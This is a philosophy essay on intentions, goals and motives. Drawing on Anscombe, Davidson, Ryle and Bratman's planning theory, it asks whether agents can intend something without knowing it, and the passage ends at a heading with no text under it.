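# Intentions as dispositions to act: can an agent have a goal or motive without knowing what it is or why it has it?

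## What are intentions, goals and motives?

An intention is the state of being settled on doing something, now or later. For someone who intends to move house, the question of whether to move is settled unless something reopens it, whereas someone who only wants to move may still be undecided. Philosophers disagree about what this state is. Some say it is a disposition to act, meaning a standing tendency to behave in a certain way under certain conditions. Others say it is part of a plan, and still others say it comes with a special kind of knowledge of one's own action.

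These views differ on whether someone can have an intention without knowing it. Everyday opinion is also inconsistent, since people treat each person as the authority on what he means to do but will also say that a friend has no idea what she is really after. Some of the conflict is only apparent, because intentions, goals and motives are different things, and there are several things about each that a person might not know.

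### Three forms of intention

Much of the modern discussion goes back to the British philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Her book *Intention* (1957) introduced the subject under three headings: intention for the future, intentional action, and the intention with which someone acts.

On Monday Maria decides to bake a cake for her neighbour's birthday on Saturday. She now has an intention for the future, or prospective intention, although she hasn't acted on it yet. On Thursday she buys flour and eggs. If the shopkeeper asks what they are for, she can say that she is going to bake a cake. Her answer gives the intention with which she is shopping, which is her further purpose in buying the ingredients. On Saturday morning she intentionally beats the eggs. If her elbow had caught the carton and two eggs had broken on the floor, she would have broken them unintentionally.

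An intention for the future is easy to confuse with a prediction, since the same sentence can express either. *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31* (Speaks, 2004) gives the example "I am going to fail this exam". A student who is predicting will back this up with evidence, such as having failed every other exam in the class. A student who intends to fail will say what he finds attractive about failing, perhaps that it will annoy his parents. Maria's "I'm baking on Saturday" expresses an intention, not a prediction based on what she did on past Saturdays.

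The forms usually occur together, but each can occur without the others. From Monday to Thursday, Maria had an intention but took no steps to carry it out. Donald Davidson, the American philosopher whose work shaped most later theories of action, came to call this "pure intending". Kieran Setiya's *Intention* (2009), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the example of someone who intends to write a book review but has not yet opened the book. A man can also drum his fingers on the table intentionally and, when asked why, truthfully answer "for no particular reason". He has no further end, so there is no intention with which he is drumming.

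Foreseen side effects are harder to classify. Anscombe imagined a man who pumps water into the cistern of a house after someone else has poisoned the source. If he knows about the poison but says he didn't care about it and was only doing his job, Anscombe held that his reply is not one of the answers that mark an action as intentional. By her test, he does not poison the household intentionally. Setiya holds that such a man does poison the inhabitants intentionally, though he never intended to. If Setiya is right, people can do things intentionally without intending to do them, so evidence that someone did a thing intentionally does not settle whether he intended it. This matters when someone infers an unacknowledged intention from what a person knowingly brought about.

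Anscombe thought the three uses of "intention" were related, unlike the meanings of "bank", but that philosophers did not understand how. Most philosophers since Davidson have explained the connection by treating intention as a state of mind that exists before the action and that the action carries out. A minority who follow Anscombe, including Michael Thompson, deny that there is any such separate state. On their view, to intend to bake a cake is already to be on the way to baking one, however little progress one has made.

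If Maria's intention is a state of her mind, not knowing about it would be something like not knowing about a grudge she holds, but if it is an action she has barely begun, it would mean not knowing what she is doing. Anscombe thought agents know their intentional actions without observing themselves (she called this practical knowledge), so she would find the second kind of ignorance much harder to make sense of.

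### Goals, and states of mind that represent them

The word "goal" has two uses that are easily confused. *Motor Representation in Goal Ascription* (Sinigaglia and Butterfill, 2016) illustrates them with Lucina, a woman waving her arms in the street. Her movements may have many outcomes, such as catching your attention, hailing a taxi, or giving her some exercise. At least one of these is what the waving is for, and in the everyday sense that outcome is her goal. But psychologists and philosophers sometimes also use "goal" for the mental state that directs her waving at a taxi. Sinigaglia and Butterfill use the word only for the outcome.

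A practical reason to treat a goal as an outcome is that an observer can then identify it without first having any view about the agent's mind. People seem to do something like this all the time. Someone watching a person reach for an object will often look at the object before the hand arrives, and temporarily interfering with the watcher's own motor abilities disrupts these glances. Sinigaglia and Butterfill take this as part of the evidence that the watcher's motor system identifies the goal without any judgement about what the other person believes or wants.

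Movements have many outcomes, and an intention can make one of them the goal. For example, Lucina intends to stop a taxi, and this intention guides her arms. Sinigaglia and Butterfill defend the further possibility that a motor representation makes an outcome the goal. The brain uses motor representations to control movement, and they can represent outcomes, such as grasping a particular ball, as well as the positions of joints. A motor representation sets off processes resembling planning, whose function is to produce movements that bring the outcome about. Unlike an intention, it plays no part in practical reasoning, and nobody infers anything from it in the way that one infers from a belief.

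We can also explain directedness without representation, by saying that the behaviour has the function of producing the outcome. Ants building a nest are a plausible example. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum observe in *Action* that ants act in a sense in which a fire burning a log does not, but it would take a further argument to show that any ant has the finished nest in mind.

In the outcome sense, then, it takes fairly little for an agent to have a goal it does not know about. If function is enough for a goal, and ants do not represent the nest, then ants have such a goal. The claim gets more interesting with each of three additions: that the agent represents the outcome, that this representation guides what it does, and that the agent is settled on bringing the outcome about. Only the last makes the goal an intention, so an argument for either of the first two does not yet show that the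 agent has an intention.

### Motives

A motive is what moves an agent to act or to intend. Anscombe noted that people don't sharply distinguish motive from intention in everyday speech, but she took motive to be the wider notion. To see why, suppose that three people on the street each bake a cake for the same neighbour. Maria does it because he drove her to hospital last winter, Tom does it out of friendship, and Ines does it so that he will lend her his van.

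Maria has what Anscombe called a backward-looking motive, one that points to something in the past. Anscombe's example was revenge, as in "I killed him because he killed my brother." Gratitude is also backward-looking. Tom has what she called an interpretative motive, or motive-in-general. When we say he acts "out of friendship", we are interpreting what he is doing, without mentioning any particular past event or any result he is trying to obtain. Ines has a forward-looking motive. Hers is the only one of the three that is itself an intention, because she bakes with the intention of getting the loan of the van.

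Anscombe gave a test that distinguishes Ines from Maria and Tom. For someone to do one thing in order that another should happen, she must treat the admission "but if I do this, that won't happen" as incompatible with having that intention. If Ines accepts that the neighbour sold his van last week, she may still bake the cake, but no longer in order to borrow the van. No such news would undermine Maria's or Tom's motives, because they do not depend on what the cake will lead to.

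Maria and Tom, then, can have exactly the same intention. Each is settled on baking a cake and handing it over on Saturday, and they may have no further plans for it. If asked what they were going to do, they would give the same answer. They differ only in motive, so knowing exactly what one intends does not guarantee knowing one's motive.

Anscombe distinguished backward-looking motives from mere causes, which are earlier events that set off later ones. Two of her examples, excerpted in the University of Notre Dame's *Anscombe’s Intention*, show the difference. A man knocks a cup off a table because he thought he saw a face at the window and jumped. Another man kills someone because that person killed his father. Both explanations refer to something earlier than the act, but only the second gives a reason for acting. For Anscombe, the difference is that a backward-looking motive involves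 ideas of good and harm. Maria's gratitude depends on her seeing the drive to hospital as a good turn, but the man at the table would have jumped whether he thought faces at windows were good or bad.

She went further and said that a motive is not a cause at all. Davidson disagreed, and his argument is strong. Piñeros Glasscock and Tenenbaum explain it through Larry, who goes to Gus the barber. Larry wants a haircut and believes he can get one there. He also wants a bottle of cream soda and believes that Gus sells it. Either desire, with its matching belief, would make sense of the trip, but suppose he went for the haircut. Davidson held that this is true because the desire for a haircut and the matching belief caused him to go, and the desire for cream soda did not.

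Philosophers who reject causal accounts reply by appealing to what the agent would have done in other circumstances. Mary finds asparagus delicious and also thinks it is healthy. If she would have eaten it even if it had no taste, but not if it had been bad for her, then health was her reason. They hold that these facts depend on her purposes in acting, with no need for causes. Whichever side is right, Larry and Mary each have two reasons available and act on one. Each could sincerely name the wrong one, so it is at least conceivable that people can be mistaken about their own motives.

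A motive need not be conscious, either. Speaks reads Anscombe as allowing that a desire for apples may get someone out of her chair to fetch one without ever appearing as an event in her stream of consciousness. The point is modest, because she could presumably say straight away why she got up if anyone asked.

### Not knowing that, what or why

A person may be ignorant about an intention in at least three ways.

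An agent may not know *that* she has an intention. For example, a woman might spend months turning down long projects at work, letting her professional subscriptions lapse and taking her books home a few at a time. Her colleagues are sure that she is settled on leaving, but she would sincerely say that she has decided nothing. Her colleagues may be right, or she may only have a strong wish to go, which shapes her conduct without her being settled on anything. The example is compatible with both descriptions, and theories of intention differ on which is correct.

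Someone may instead know that he intends to do something but not know what. A man walks into the kitchen and cannot remember what he came for, though he is sure he came to do something. Then he sees the scissors and remembers. Someone may also not know what he intends because he mistakenly believes he intends something else.

Finally, an agent may know what she intends without knowing why she intends it. For example, a reviewer may knowingly and intentionally write a harsh report on a colleague's draft. He believes he is doing it to improve the draft, but his motive is envy.

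Not knowing a fact about one's action is different from each of these. In the University of Notre Dame excerpts, Anscombe describes a man who knows that he is sawing a plank but not that he is sawing Smith's plank. He knows the same act of sawing under one description and not under the other. He is ignorant of something he is doing, but he has no hidden intention to saw Smith's plank. People often mistake an effect that someone failed to notice for a sign of what he secretly intended.

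Anscombe distinguished not knowing what one is doing from not knowing why. She defined intentional actions as those to which a certain sense of the question "Why?" applies. The question does not apply if the agent truthfully replies "I did not know I was doing that", so the agent was not doing that thing intentionally. It does still apply if the reply is "I don't know why I did it", even though the agent has no answer. Her account therefore leaves some room for ignorance of why one acts, even though it ties intentional action closely to self-knowledge.

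Speaks thinks that agents can be more mistaken about why they act than her account allows. As he reconstructs her account, an intentional action differs from a reflex, such as the jerk of a leg when a doctor taps the knee, because the agent knows without observation what caused it. But a self-deceived person, like the reviewer, acts intentionally while holding false beliefs about why. Speaks sees no way around this counterexample. It does seem to defeat that way of distinguishing intentional actions from reflexes, but it doesn't affect the weaker claim that anyone who acts intentionally knows at least something of what he is doing.

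Asking why someone did something can be asking for a further purpose, a reason that would justify the action, or a cause. ("Why" can also ask for evidence for a claim, but that sense isn't relevant here.) If Maria is baking a cake, her purpose may be to give it to her neighbour on his birthday. Her justification may be that he was kind to her and a kindness deserves some return. A cause may be that she walked past a bakery on Monday morning, and the smell made her think of a cake when she might otherwise have thought of a scarf. All three answers can be true together, and she may know the first two without knowing the third. Hardly anyone would conclude from this that she doesn't know her own motive. The reviewer's ignorance is more serious, because the reason he would give is not the one he is acting on.

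Someone can also fail to know the purpose of what she is doing without deceiving herself. A baker's apprentice leaves the dough overnight because that is how her teacher does it. She knows exactly what she intends to do, and she may even have a purpose of her own, to do the job properly. But she could not explain what the overnight rest is for, though her teacher could.

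## Is an intention a disposition to act?

According to the simplest dispositional analysis, to intend to do something is to be disposed to do it when one believes the occasion has come. If Maria forms an intention on Monday to bake on Saturday morning, she becomes disposed to start baking when she believes that it is Saturday morning and the kitchen is free. On this analysis, her intention is that disposition, and she can have it while she is asleep or filling in a tax return.

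This analysis doesn't require Maria to know about her intention. A glass tends to break when struck, but it doesn't represent its own brittleness. Similarly, a man may not notice that he tends to raise his voice whenever his brother visits. Maria does have to believe that the occasion to act has come, but that belief is about the day and the kitchen, not about herself.

If an intention is a disposition to act, then the woman who takes her books home from work a few at a time already intends to leave, provided she would resign as soon as a suitable post came up. Her sincere denial would then be mistaken.

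### Ryle's attack on hidden episodes

The idea goes back to the Oxford philosopher Gilbert Ryle, who in *The Concept of Mind* (1949) attacked what he called the official doctrine about the mind, which he traced to Descartes. On that doctrine, verbs such as "know", "hope" and "intend" refer to episodes in a private stream of consciousness, which its owner observes directly and everyone else can only guess at. An intention unknown to its owner would then be close to a contradiction. Ryle noted that Freud's evidence was awkward for the doctrine, because it seemed to show that people can act on impulses they vigorously disavow. Defenders responded by limiting their claim of direct knowledge to normal circumstances.

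Ryle thought it was a category mistake to treat the mind as a set of hidden events behind a person's actions. A visitor to Oxford makes the same kind of mistake if, after seeing the colleges, libraries and laboratories, he asks where the university is, as if it were one more building. The university is the way those places are organised. Similarly, Ryle held that to describe someone's mind is to describe how that person acts and would act.

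Ryle's example was a soldier who hits the bull's eye. To find out whether this was skill or luck, Ryle would look at the soldier's other shots, and at whether he still gets near the centre when the wind is stronger or the target is moving. The soldier himself might need this evidence. Ryle thought that people judge their own performances in much the same way as they judge other people's.

Ryle applied this approach mainly to skills, character traits and motives. On his account, if a man boasts from vanity, his boasting fits a general pattern of doing what he thinks will win admiration and envy whenever he sees a chance to win them. *Ryle on Motives and Dispositions* (Alvarez, 2015) supports Anscombe's objection that someone can act from vanity just once without being a vain person. The objection is weaker against a dispositional account of intention, because a disposition need not be a character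 trait, or show itself more than once, just as a fragile glass breaks only once. Maria's disposition to bake on Saturday can begin on Monday and end when the cake is in its tin.

### When the disposition is blocked, or never triggered

A glass that stays in a cupboard for fifty years is brittle the whole time, and a person can similarly have an intention without ever acting on it. Davidson's example of pure intending is a man who intends to build a squirrel house but never takes any step towards it. Ferrero (2013), in *A Companion to Davidson*, points out that this is easy to understand if the man only intends to build it one day, because he may never come to believe that the day has arrived. The case is harder to understand if he intends to build it this Saturday, believes on Saturday that the time has come, and still does nothing.

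The simple analysis seems to imply that he never had the intention, or that he has lost it. A defender can answer that something blocked the disposition. A glass wrapped in packing foam is still brittle, although it would survive a knock, and tiredness may likewise stop someone from acting on an intention he still has. This answer is reasonable, but if every failure to act could count as a blocked disposition, no behaviour would ever show that somebody lacked an intention. We therefore need separate evidence of the obstacle, for example that he starts sawing the following Saturday after a good night's sleep. Anyone who attributes a secret intention to a friend who never acts on it should have evidence of this kind.

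The opposite problem is that the disposition might persist when it should not. Schmidt intends to go to the theatre at seven, but at six an earthquake devastates the city. If his intention is a disposition to go at seven whatever happens, then he is still disposed to go after the earthquake, and he would have to be irrational to have such an intention. Ferrero and others have concluded that ordinary intentions contain hidden conditions. On a simple version of their view, Schmidt really intends to go at seven if he then finds it advisable.

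Gillessen (2017), in *Reasoning with Unconditional Intention*, argues that no hidden conditions are needed, because an unconditional intention to go is not an intention to go no matter what. If it were, Schmidt could reason from "I intend to go" to "I intend to go if there has been an earthquake", and he can't. Gillessen also describes a saleswoman, Meyer, who is driving to San Francisco and has picked Highway 101 over another road, though she knows nothing in favour of either. When a hitchhiker asks whether she intends to take it even if it rains, she sensibly says yes. An unconditional intention therefore covers some circumstances the agent hadn't considered, but not all.

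In *Flat intentions* (2017), Gillessen accepts that intentions dispose people to do foolish things, but says these dispositions are only pro tanto, meaning that they push towards an action but can be outweighed. A magnet held above a pin pulls it upwards even when the pull is too weak to lift it. Similarly, Schmidt's intention still inclines him towards the theatre after the earthquake, but he stays at home because he also has the habit of reconsidering his plans when something dramatic happens.

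This reply seems right, but it complicates the analysis. On this view, what Schmidt will do depends on both his intention and his habits of reconsideration, which he could not describe in any detail. Davidson observed that nobody can list everything that would make him hold back from doing what he intends. So even a person who knows that he intends to go to the theatre has only a rough idea of the circumstances in which he would act on that intention.

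### Habits and reflexes

A patient whose leg jerks when a doctor taps the knee is disposed to kick but does not intend to. The simple analysis gives the right result here, because the leg moves regardless of what the patient believes the occasion to be.

Habits are a more serious problem. *Habitual Actions and Intentionality* (Felletti, 2023) defines them as dispositions, acquired through repetition, to perform certain actions in certain situations. People sometimes act on a habit when they intend to do something else. William James described a man who went to change for dinner and absent-mindedly undressed and went to bed. Being in his bedroom in the evening disposed him to go to bed, but he intended to dress for dinner.

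A defender can reply that the man never took it to be bedtime, and would have said so if asked. This reply handles slips, but not habits that work as they should. Someone who takes off his watch every night on entering the bedroom would agree that it was time to take it off, so the simple analysis implies that he intends to do so each time, which is at least debatable. Felletti argues that the agent's intentions do not cause habitual actions. In her view, the habit and the situation explain them, although the agent can still control what he is doing, and the habit stays connected to the goals he had when he formed it.

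We can't separate habits from intentions by asking whether someone acted automatically. In *Acting automatically*, Hertzberg (2023) criticises Ryle for conflating two uses of "automatically". One describes someone who does a thing well without paying attention, such as an experienced cook chopping onions. The other describes someone whose action misfires, such as a commuter who throws his briefcase into the rubbish bin and carries the rubbish to work. The cook's lack of attention is no reason to deny that she intends to chop the onions.

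Ryle's own contrast between habits and skills suggests a better test. He called a habit a "single-track" disposition because it produces one kind of response to one kind of situation, whereas the marksman's skill produces different responses as conditions change. An intention is more like the skill. Maria's intention to bake a cake could lead her to the shop, to a neighbour's kitchen if her oven broke, or to a recipe without eggs if the shop had none.

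### Intentions as clusters of dispositions

Núñez (2019), in *Intending Recalcitrant Social Ends*, develops a stronger version of the view. He assumes functionalism, the theory that a mental state is the kind of state it is because of the role it plays. He takes his account of intention's role from Bratman and Alfred Mele, another philosopher of action, and argues that a cluster of three dispositions plays that role.

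The first disposition is what Núñez calls end stability. A person who intends an end treats it as a settled goal. She compares how things are with how they would be if she had reached it, and adjusts what she does when they differ. Unless new reasons come up, she doesn't give up the goal or keep asking herself whether to pursue it. The second, end consistency, is the disposition to rule out further ends that she believes would prevent this one. The third, means-end coherence, is the disposition to work out suitable means, intend them, and take them if she can. Stopping on success follows from end stability, because once she finds that she has reached the end, she has nothing left to adjust.

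Núñez uses the cluster to argue that people can intend the actions of others. In his example, he intends that he and his friends get together for beers on Friday, although he can't make them come. He is disposed to send emails and make calls, and he avoids reminding one friend of a debt, which might keep that friend away. The simple analysis rules out such an intention, because it identifies intending with a disposition to do the thing intended, and Núñez can't do his friends' part.

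Many philosophers would say that he doesn't intend this, because they hold that a person can only intend her own actions, or only what she believes she can control. An opponent might say that Núñez merely intends to do what he can to get his friends there, which would explain his silence about the debt just as well. Núñez grants that his claim may not fit the way English speakers use "intention", but says he is concerned with the state that plays the role. Who is right does not matter much for the question of self-knowledge, because the same dispositions show what he is aiming at on either description.

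More importantly, Núñez's account of intention doesn't require a belief that the end will come about. He argues that if we kept the word "intention" for states that include this belief, we would need another word for a state that settles deliberation and guides action in all the same ways without it. Intending also doesn't always involve planning on the assumption of success. Someone who intends to walk to work before it rains may be 99% sure of managing it and still carry an umbrella, because getting wet would be terrible.

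On the view that an intention is a cluster of dispositions, an agent who intends to bake a cake must represent that end and have beliefs about obstacles and means, but she doesn't need to believe that she will bake it or that she intends anything. If intending included believing that one would act, everyone with an intention would also have a belief about her own future conduct.

The account explains intending an end partly by a disposition to intend the means. This may look circular, but the circle is probably harmless because the series of means comes to an end. To intend to phone a friend is to tend to look for his number and dial it, and the series stops at actions such as pressing a key, which people do without any further means.

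Some philosophers think an intention needs a link to consciousness. Brozzo (2020), in *A Role for Conscious Accessibility in Skilled Action*, argues that people are irrational for having conflicting attitudes only if they know that the attitudes conflict. Since people can be irrational for having conflicting intentions, she concludes that they must be able to become conscious of what they intend, though they need not always be conscious of it. In an example she takes from Mele, someone can intend to fly to Corsica even while asleep, because they could bring the plan to mind at another time.

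Brozzo's argument better supports a limit on when we can criticize an agent than a limit on what an agent can intend. Suppose a woman is disposed to pursue two ends and has no way of noticing that they conflict. Her inability to notice the conflict may be a good excuse for pursuing both, but it doesn't show that she lacks either disposition.

### Two people with umbrellas

Paul and Nadia each take an umbrella from the stand by the front door every morning, Paul from habit and Nadia to stay dry. An observer couldn't tell the difference on an ordinary grey morning, and would have to look at what they do when something changes.

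| What changes | Paul (habit) | Nadia (to stay dry) |
|---|---|---|
| The forecast promises a cloudless day | Takes the umbrella | Leaves it at home |
| Someone has moved the umbrella to the cellar | Reaches towards the stand, then goes out without it | Looks for it, or puts on a raincoat |
| The fabric has a large tear | Takes the torn umbrella | Mends it or takes another one |
| A colleague offers her or him a lift from door to door | Takes the umbrella | Leaves it at home |

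Nadia's responses differ, but they all make sense if she is trying to stay dry. She tries another means when one fails, and stops bothering when she will stay dry anyway. Paul's behaviour depends on the stand and the front door, and hardly at all on whether he will get wet.

No single response is conclusive. Nadia might take the umbrella on a cloudless day because she distrusts the forecast. Paul might go down to the cellar to look for his. If he was then content with a torn umbrella and carried it in bright sunshine, it would seem that he had a goal after all, which was to have the umbrella with him. An observer who varies more of the circumstances can better judge whether there is a goal and what it is.

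The history of the behaviour can also be misleading. Paul may have started carrying an umbrella years ago, after a soaking, with the same intention that Nadia has now, and kept the habit after he no longer had the intention.

If someone asked Nadia and Paul why they carried umbrellas, both would probably say "to stay dry". Nadia would be right, but Paul would be giving a sensible explanation of why people carry umbrellas and a poor one of why he does. If their neighbour Vera said she carried hers purely out of habit but responded to all four changes exactly as Nadia does, her behaviour would be good evidence of a goal she doesn't recognise.

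The four responses are weaker evidence of an intention, because a strong enough wish to stay dry might produce them all. To find out whether she is settled on staying dry, we would also want to know whether she reconsiders it each morning and whether she turns down plans that would leave her in the rain without cover.

### Davidson's all-out judgement

Davidson at first denied that intentions were distinct states of mind. He held that to say someone acts with a certain intention is only to redescribe the action in terms of the desire and belief that caused it. This doesn't work for the man with the squirrel house, because he has done nothing to redescribe. Davidson later held that an intention is what he called an all-out judgement that an action is desirable.

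Maria may judge that baking the cake is desirable in so far as it will please her neighbour, and undesirable in so far as it will use up her Saturday morning. Both judgements are qualified, and she could hold them for weeks without doing anything. If she judges without qualification that baking the cake is the thing to do, she has made an all-out judgement. Davidson counted desires among the qualified judgements, which is why he thought an intention could not simply be a desire.

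His account improves on the simple dispositional analysis by connecting intentions with reasons. A blow to the head might leave someone with a tendency to buy flour whenever they thought it was Thursday. This tendency would meet the simple analysis's conditions for an intention, but it would be odd to call it one if the person saw no reason to buy flour.

However, people also seem to form intentions without judging one option to be better. Meyer has no view about which road is preferable, but she intends to take Highway 101. Ferrero raises this problem, which he credits to Bratman, and adds another. If an intention is an all-out judgement, Davidson can't easily explain how someone with that judgement could believe the time to act has come and still fail to act. Davidson explains weakness of will as acting on an all-out judgement that goes against one's overall weighing of the reasons, but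 here the judgement may be sound, and the failure comes after it.

The two accounts might be combined. Just as glass is brittle because of its structure, an agent may often have the dispositions that make up an intention because of an all-out judgement. In Meyer's case, something else would have to underlie them, perhaps just the act of choosing.

Davidson's account also allows for unknown intentions. He accepted that the man could intend to build a squirrel house without deciding to or thinking about it, so the man may have no decision to remember. But people can usually say what they judge worth doing, while they are often poor at describing their own tendencies. So if Davidson is right, unknown intentions should be less common than the dispositional view suggests.

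### Thompson: intending as being under way

Thompson holds that to intend to do something is already to be on the way to doing it. Some ordinary ways of speaking make this view less strange than it first sounds. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Setiya points out that "I am crossing the road" can be true even if a car hits the speaker at the first step. One can also say that a friend "is visiting the zoo next Thursday" before he has done anything about it. Thompson's view does not depend on these ways of speaking, because he allows that progress may be so slight that it would be odd to mention it.

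One argument for the view is that when we can explain what someone is doing by citing an action, we can also explain it by citing an intention. If Maria is buying flour because she is baking a cake, it seems to follow that she is buying it because she intends to bake one. We should expect this if intending to bake is a way of being engaged in baking. The view would also explain why intentions are always intentions to do something, since actions are the only things one can be in the middle of doing.

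Setiya finds these arguments inconclusive. If an intention is a mental state that guides what it represents, its object must also be something that can be in progress, and so an action.

He also raises several difficulties for Thompson. Someone might intend to blink at three o'clock tomorrow, which takes no preparation. Someone else might intend to have a drink with dinner or a dessert but not both, and it is hard to say what she is now on the way to doing. Mistakes are another problem. A man who intends to walk home by the shortest route has taken a wrong turning, so he can no longer do what he intends. If he is still on the way to doing it, something must explain how his walking is directed at an impossible outcome. The dispositional view offers an explanation: until he notices the mistake, he chooses each street because he thinks it is on the shortest route, and he would have gone the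 other way if someone had shown him a map.

*Disjunctivism about Intending* rejects both Thompson's approach and the view that intentions are mental states. It proposes instead that acting with an intention to do something is either doing it intentionally or failing in a certain kind of attempt. On this account, success and failure share no underlying state of intention.

If Thompson is right about the woman who is taking her books home, her colleagues would have to show that she is already leaving her job and that carrying the books home is part of leaving, not just that she would resign if she had the chance. If she is leaving intentionally, Anscombe would expect her to know it. On the dispositional view, she might find out that she intends to leave only when another job comes up and she accepts it at once.

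## What does the planning theory of intention add?

On the dispositional view, it is hard to tell whether the woman who takes her books home intends to leave her job or only has a strong wish to, since either could lead her to resign when a good post came up. According to the planning theory, if she has settled on leaving, she will treat her departure as fixed when she decides about other things, whereas a wish to leave would be just one consideration among many.

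The philosopher Michael Bratman developed the theory in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), where he treats intentions as elements of partial plans. Even *Disjunctivism about Intending*, which rejects the idea that intending is a plan-like state, describes it as the predominant view in philosophy. Researchers in artificial intelligence have built formal models on the theory.

In *Planning and the Stability of Intention* (1992), Bratman gives two reasons why people make some decisions in advance instead of leaving them all until the moment to act. Deliberating takes time, and there is often too little of it at that moment. People also have to coordinate what they do with other people and with their own later activities. If Maria decides on Monday to bake on Saturday morning, she can buy flour on Thursday, and a friend who knows about the plan won't invite her out at that time.

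### Filling in a plan

Bratman uses the example of his own intention to fly home to San Francisco on Sunday evening. His plan is partial at first, because he has decided to fly but not when to leave his hotel or how to get to the airport. The intention therefore gives him a problem that he wouldn't have if he merely liked the idea of going home. He has to solve it in time to catch his flight, though not immediately.

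Suppose a man who needs to get to the airport could take the afternoon limousine, but he plans to meet an old friend that afternoon, so he rules it out. If he had only wanted to see his friend, he might have weighed that pleasure against a comfortable ride. Bratman says existing intentions act as a "filter of admissibility", restricting the options a person considers. A cab and a bus both pass the filter, since the man could take either after seeing his friend. He then compares these options in the ordinary way, weighing the speed and convenience of the cab against its cost.

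Suppose he decides to take a cab at six. Until then, he doesn't keep asking himself whether to fly home after all. When he sees that it is six, he will normally try to find a cab without having to decide again.

On Bratman's account, an intention raises the question of how to carry it out, rules out incompatible options, resists reconsideration and controls conduct. Desires can also control conduct, but a desire doesn't rule out incompatible desires. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) points out that he can rationally want both to play basketball and to finish a paper today while knowing that he can't do both, but it would be irrational for him to intend to do both.

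An intention can resist reconsideration even when the facts aren't what the agent expected. In another of Bratman's examples, he decides to go to the theatre instead of a piano concert, then arrives to find that the tickets cost more than he thought. He has enough money, but he might have chosen the concert if he had known. Davidson compared an intention to "an interim report" on what seems best given one's present beliefs, and saw no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. Bratman thinks this overlooks the fact that reconsidering takes time and may upset other plans, such as an arrangement to have dinner near the theatre. If the concert would be only slightly better, reconsidering isn't worth the trouble. It can therefore be reasonable for him to go to the theatre even though he would reasonably have changed his mind if he had reconsidered.

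He still has to reconsider if he learns that the theatre has closed. In less clear cases, people seldom deliberate about whether to reconsider. Their habits determine which changes strike them as important. A person can therefore keep an intention without reviewing it, and perhaps after forgetting why she formed it.

### Why should plans be consistent?

Núñez counts consistency and means-end coherence among the dispositions that make up an intention. For Bratman they are also requirements of rationality. Consistency requires that a person be able to carry out all her intentions together if her beliefs are true. Means-end coherence requires that someone who intends an end, and believes she must intend a certain means to reach it, either intend the means or give up the end.

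Means-end coherence requires an agent to intend only the means she believes she has to intend, not everything that has to happen for her to achieve her end. Núñez (2020), in *An alternative norm of intention consistency*, uses an example from the philosopher John Broome. Someone intends to fly to Venice tomorrow and believes that she must wake at six to do so. Her neighbour's donkey wakes her at six every morning, so she doesn't need to intend to wake up then.

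In his 1987 book, Bratman justified both requirements by their usefulness. Plans that conflict, or that never specify the means, do little to help people coordinate. He argued that people who meet the requirements get more of what they rationally want in the long run.

One difficulty is that a habit that is useful in the long run may not be useful on a given day. Suppose that Helen decides, for poor reasons, to spend Saturday painting her fence, when she has much better reasons to go to the beach. Her habit of sticking to decisions generally serves her well, but this time it keeps her at home. If the usefulness of the habit makes it rational for her to paint, then making a foolish decision has helped make it rational to carry it out, which philosophers call bootstrapping. If it doesn't, she has good reason to keep a habit that makes her act irrationally. Setiya raises this dilemma in the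 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and finds neither answer appealing. On his reading, Bratman at first accepted the second answer and tried to make it less odd by distinguishing an internal from an external perspective on deliberation. Helen is doing well from the perspective of her own plans, but may not be when judged from outside them.

Bratman later adopted an idea of Broome's that removes some of the difficulty. Means-end coherence forbids a combination of attitudes but doesn't specify which one to give up. Helen breaks the rule if she intends to paint the fence, believes that she must intend to buy paint, and doesn't intend to buy any. She can fix this by forming the intention to buy paint or by giving up her plan to paint the fence, so her decision to paint it doesn't by itself give her a reason to buy paint.

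A more radical objection is that these requirements are a myth. Joseph Raz, Niko Kolodny and Sergio Tenenbaum have argued along these lines that there are only reasons for acting. If Helen has good reason to paint the fence, she has reason to get the paint, and if she has no good reason to paint it, making her intentions coherent won't help. Kolodny doubts that anyone has reason to care about what he calls "psychic tidiness".

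Bratman (2017), in *Rational Planning Agency*, concedes that practical benefits don't fully explain why the norms apply in each case. He adds that the norms track conditions for self-governance, at a single time and over time. Suppose someone intends to move abroad in May and also intends to spend May at home. Whichever she does, she won't be acting on a settled view about where to live, because she doesn't have one. This reply gives people a reason other than neatness to care about consistency. It is less convincing for trivial plans, since few people would feel that inconsistent lunch plans meant they had lost control of their lives.

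We don't need to settle this dispute to ask whether someone has an intention she doesn't know about. The evidence for the intention is that she tends to look for ways to carry it out and to avoid plans that conflict with it. Those who think the norms are a myth can accept that people have these tendencies, because they deny only that failing to follow the norms is always irrational.

### Two video games

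Bratman argues against the Simple View, which holds that someone who does a thing intentionally must have intended to do it. His best-known argument uses two video games.

He first imagines playing a single game, in which he has to guide a missile into a target. It is difficult, and he doubts that he will succeed, but he is skilled at such games and hits the target in the way he was trying to. He has hit it intentionally. The Simple View implies that he intended to hit it, which is not yet a problem.

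He then adds a second, similar game. Since he is ambidextrous, he plays both at once, one with each hand. He hits target 1 and misses target 2. He still hits target 1 intentionally, because missing target 2 doesn't change that. If he intended to hit target 1, he must also have intended to hit target 2, since he wanted to hit both equally and tried equally hard.

Finally, he supposes that the machines are linked and that he knows he can't hit both targets. If he is about to hit both at once, the machines shut down. Hitting either one earns a reward, and each is so difficult that playing both games improves his chance of the reward. He plays both and again hits target 1 through skill. On the Simple View he intended to hit target 1, and by the same reasoning as before he also intended to hit target 2. But he knew that he couldn't hit both, so these intentions would be inconsistent and he would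 be irrational to have them. Yet playing both games is clearly sensible. Bratman concludes that he intended to hit neither target, although he hit one of them intentionally.

Bratman's player watches each target separately and adjusts each hand to what he sees. His attempt on target 1 ends because he sees that he has hit that target. A defender of the Simple View might say that the only thing this player did intentionally was hit one of the two targets, but that would instead be true of a player with one gun who fired at two targets close together, hoping to hit either.

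Bratman argues that the agent's chances improve because he *tries* to hit each target, not because he intends to hit both. He can intend to try without being settled on hitting either, so the improved chances don't excuse the inconsistency.

This reply works only if intending to try is different from intending to succeed. The two may produce the same movements, but they affect his other plans differently. If he were settled on hitting target 1, he would have to treat hitting target 2 as ruled out. He doesn't, so he keeps playing the second game. Similarly, a scientist may apply for two grants knowing that she can win at most one. She wants each and works hard on both applications, but she doesn't hire an assistant for either project yet, though she might if she were planning on getting the money.

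### Goals that are not intentions

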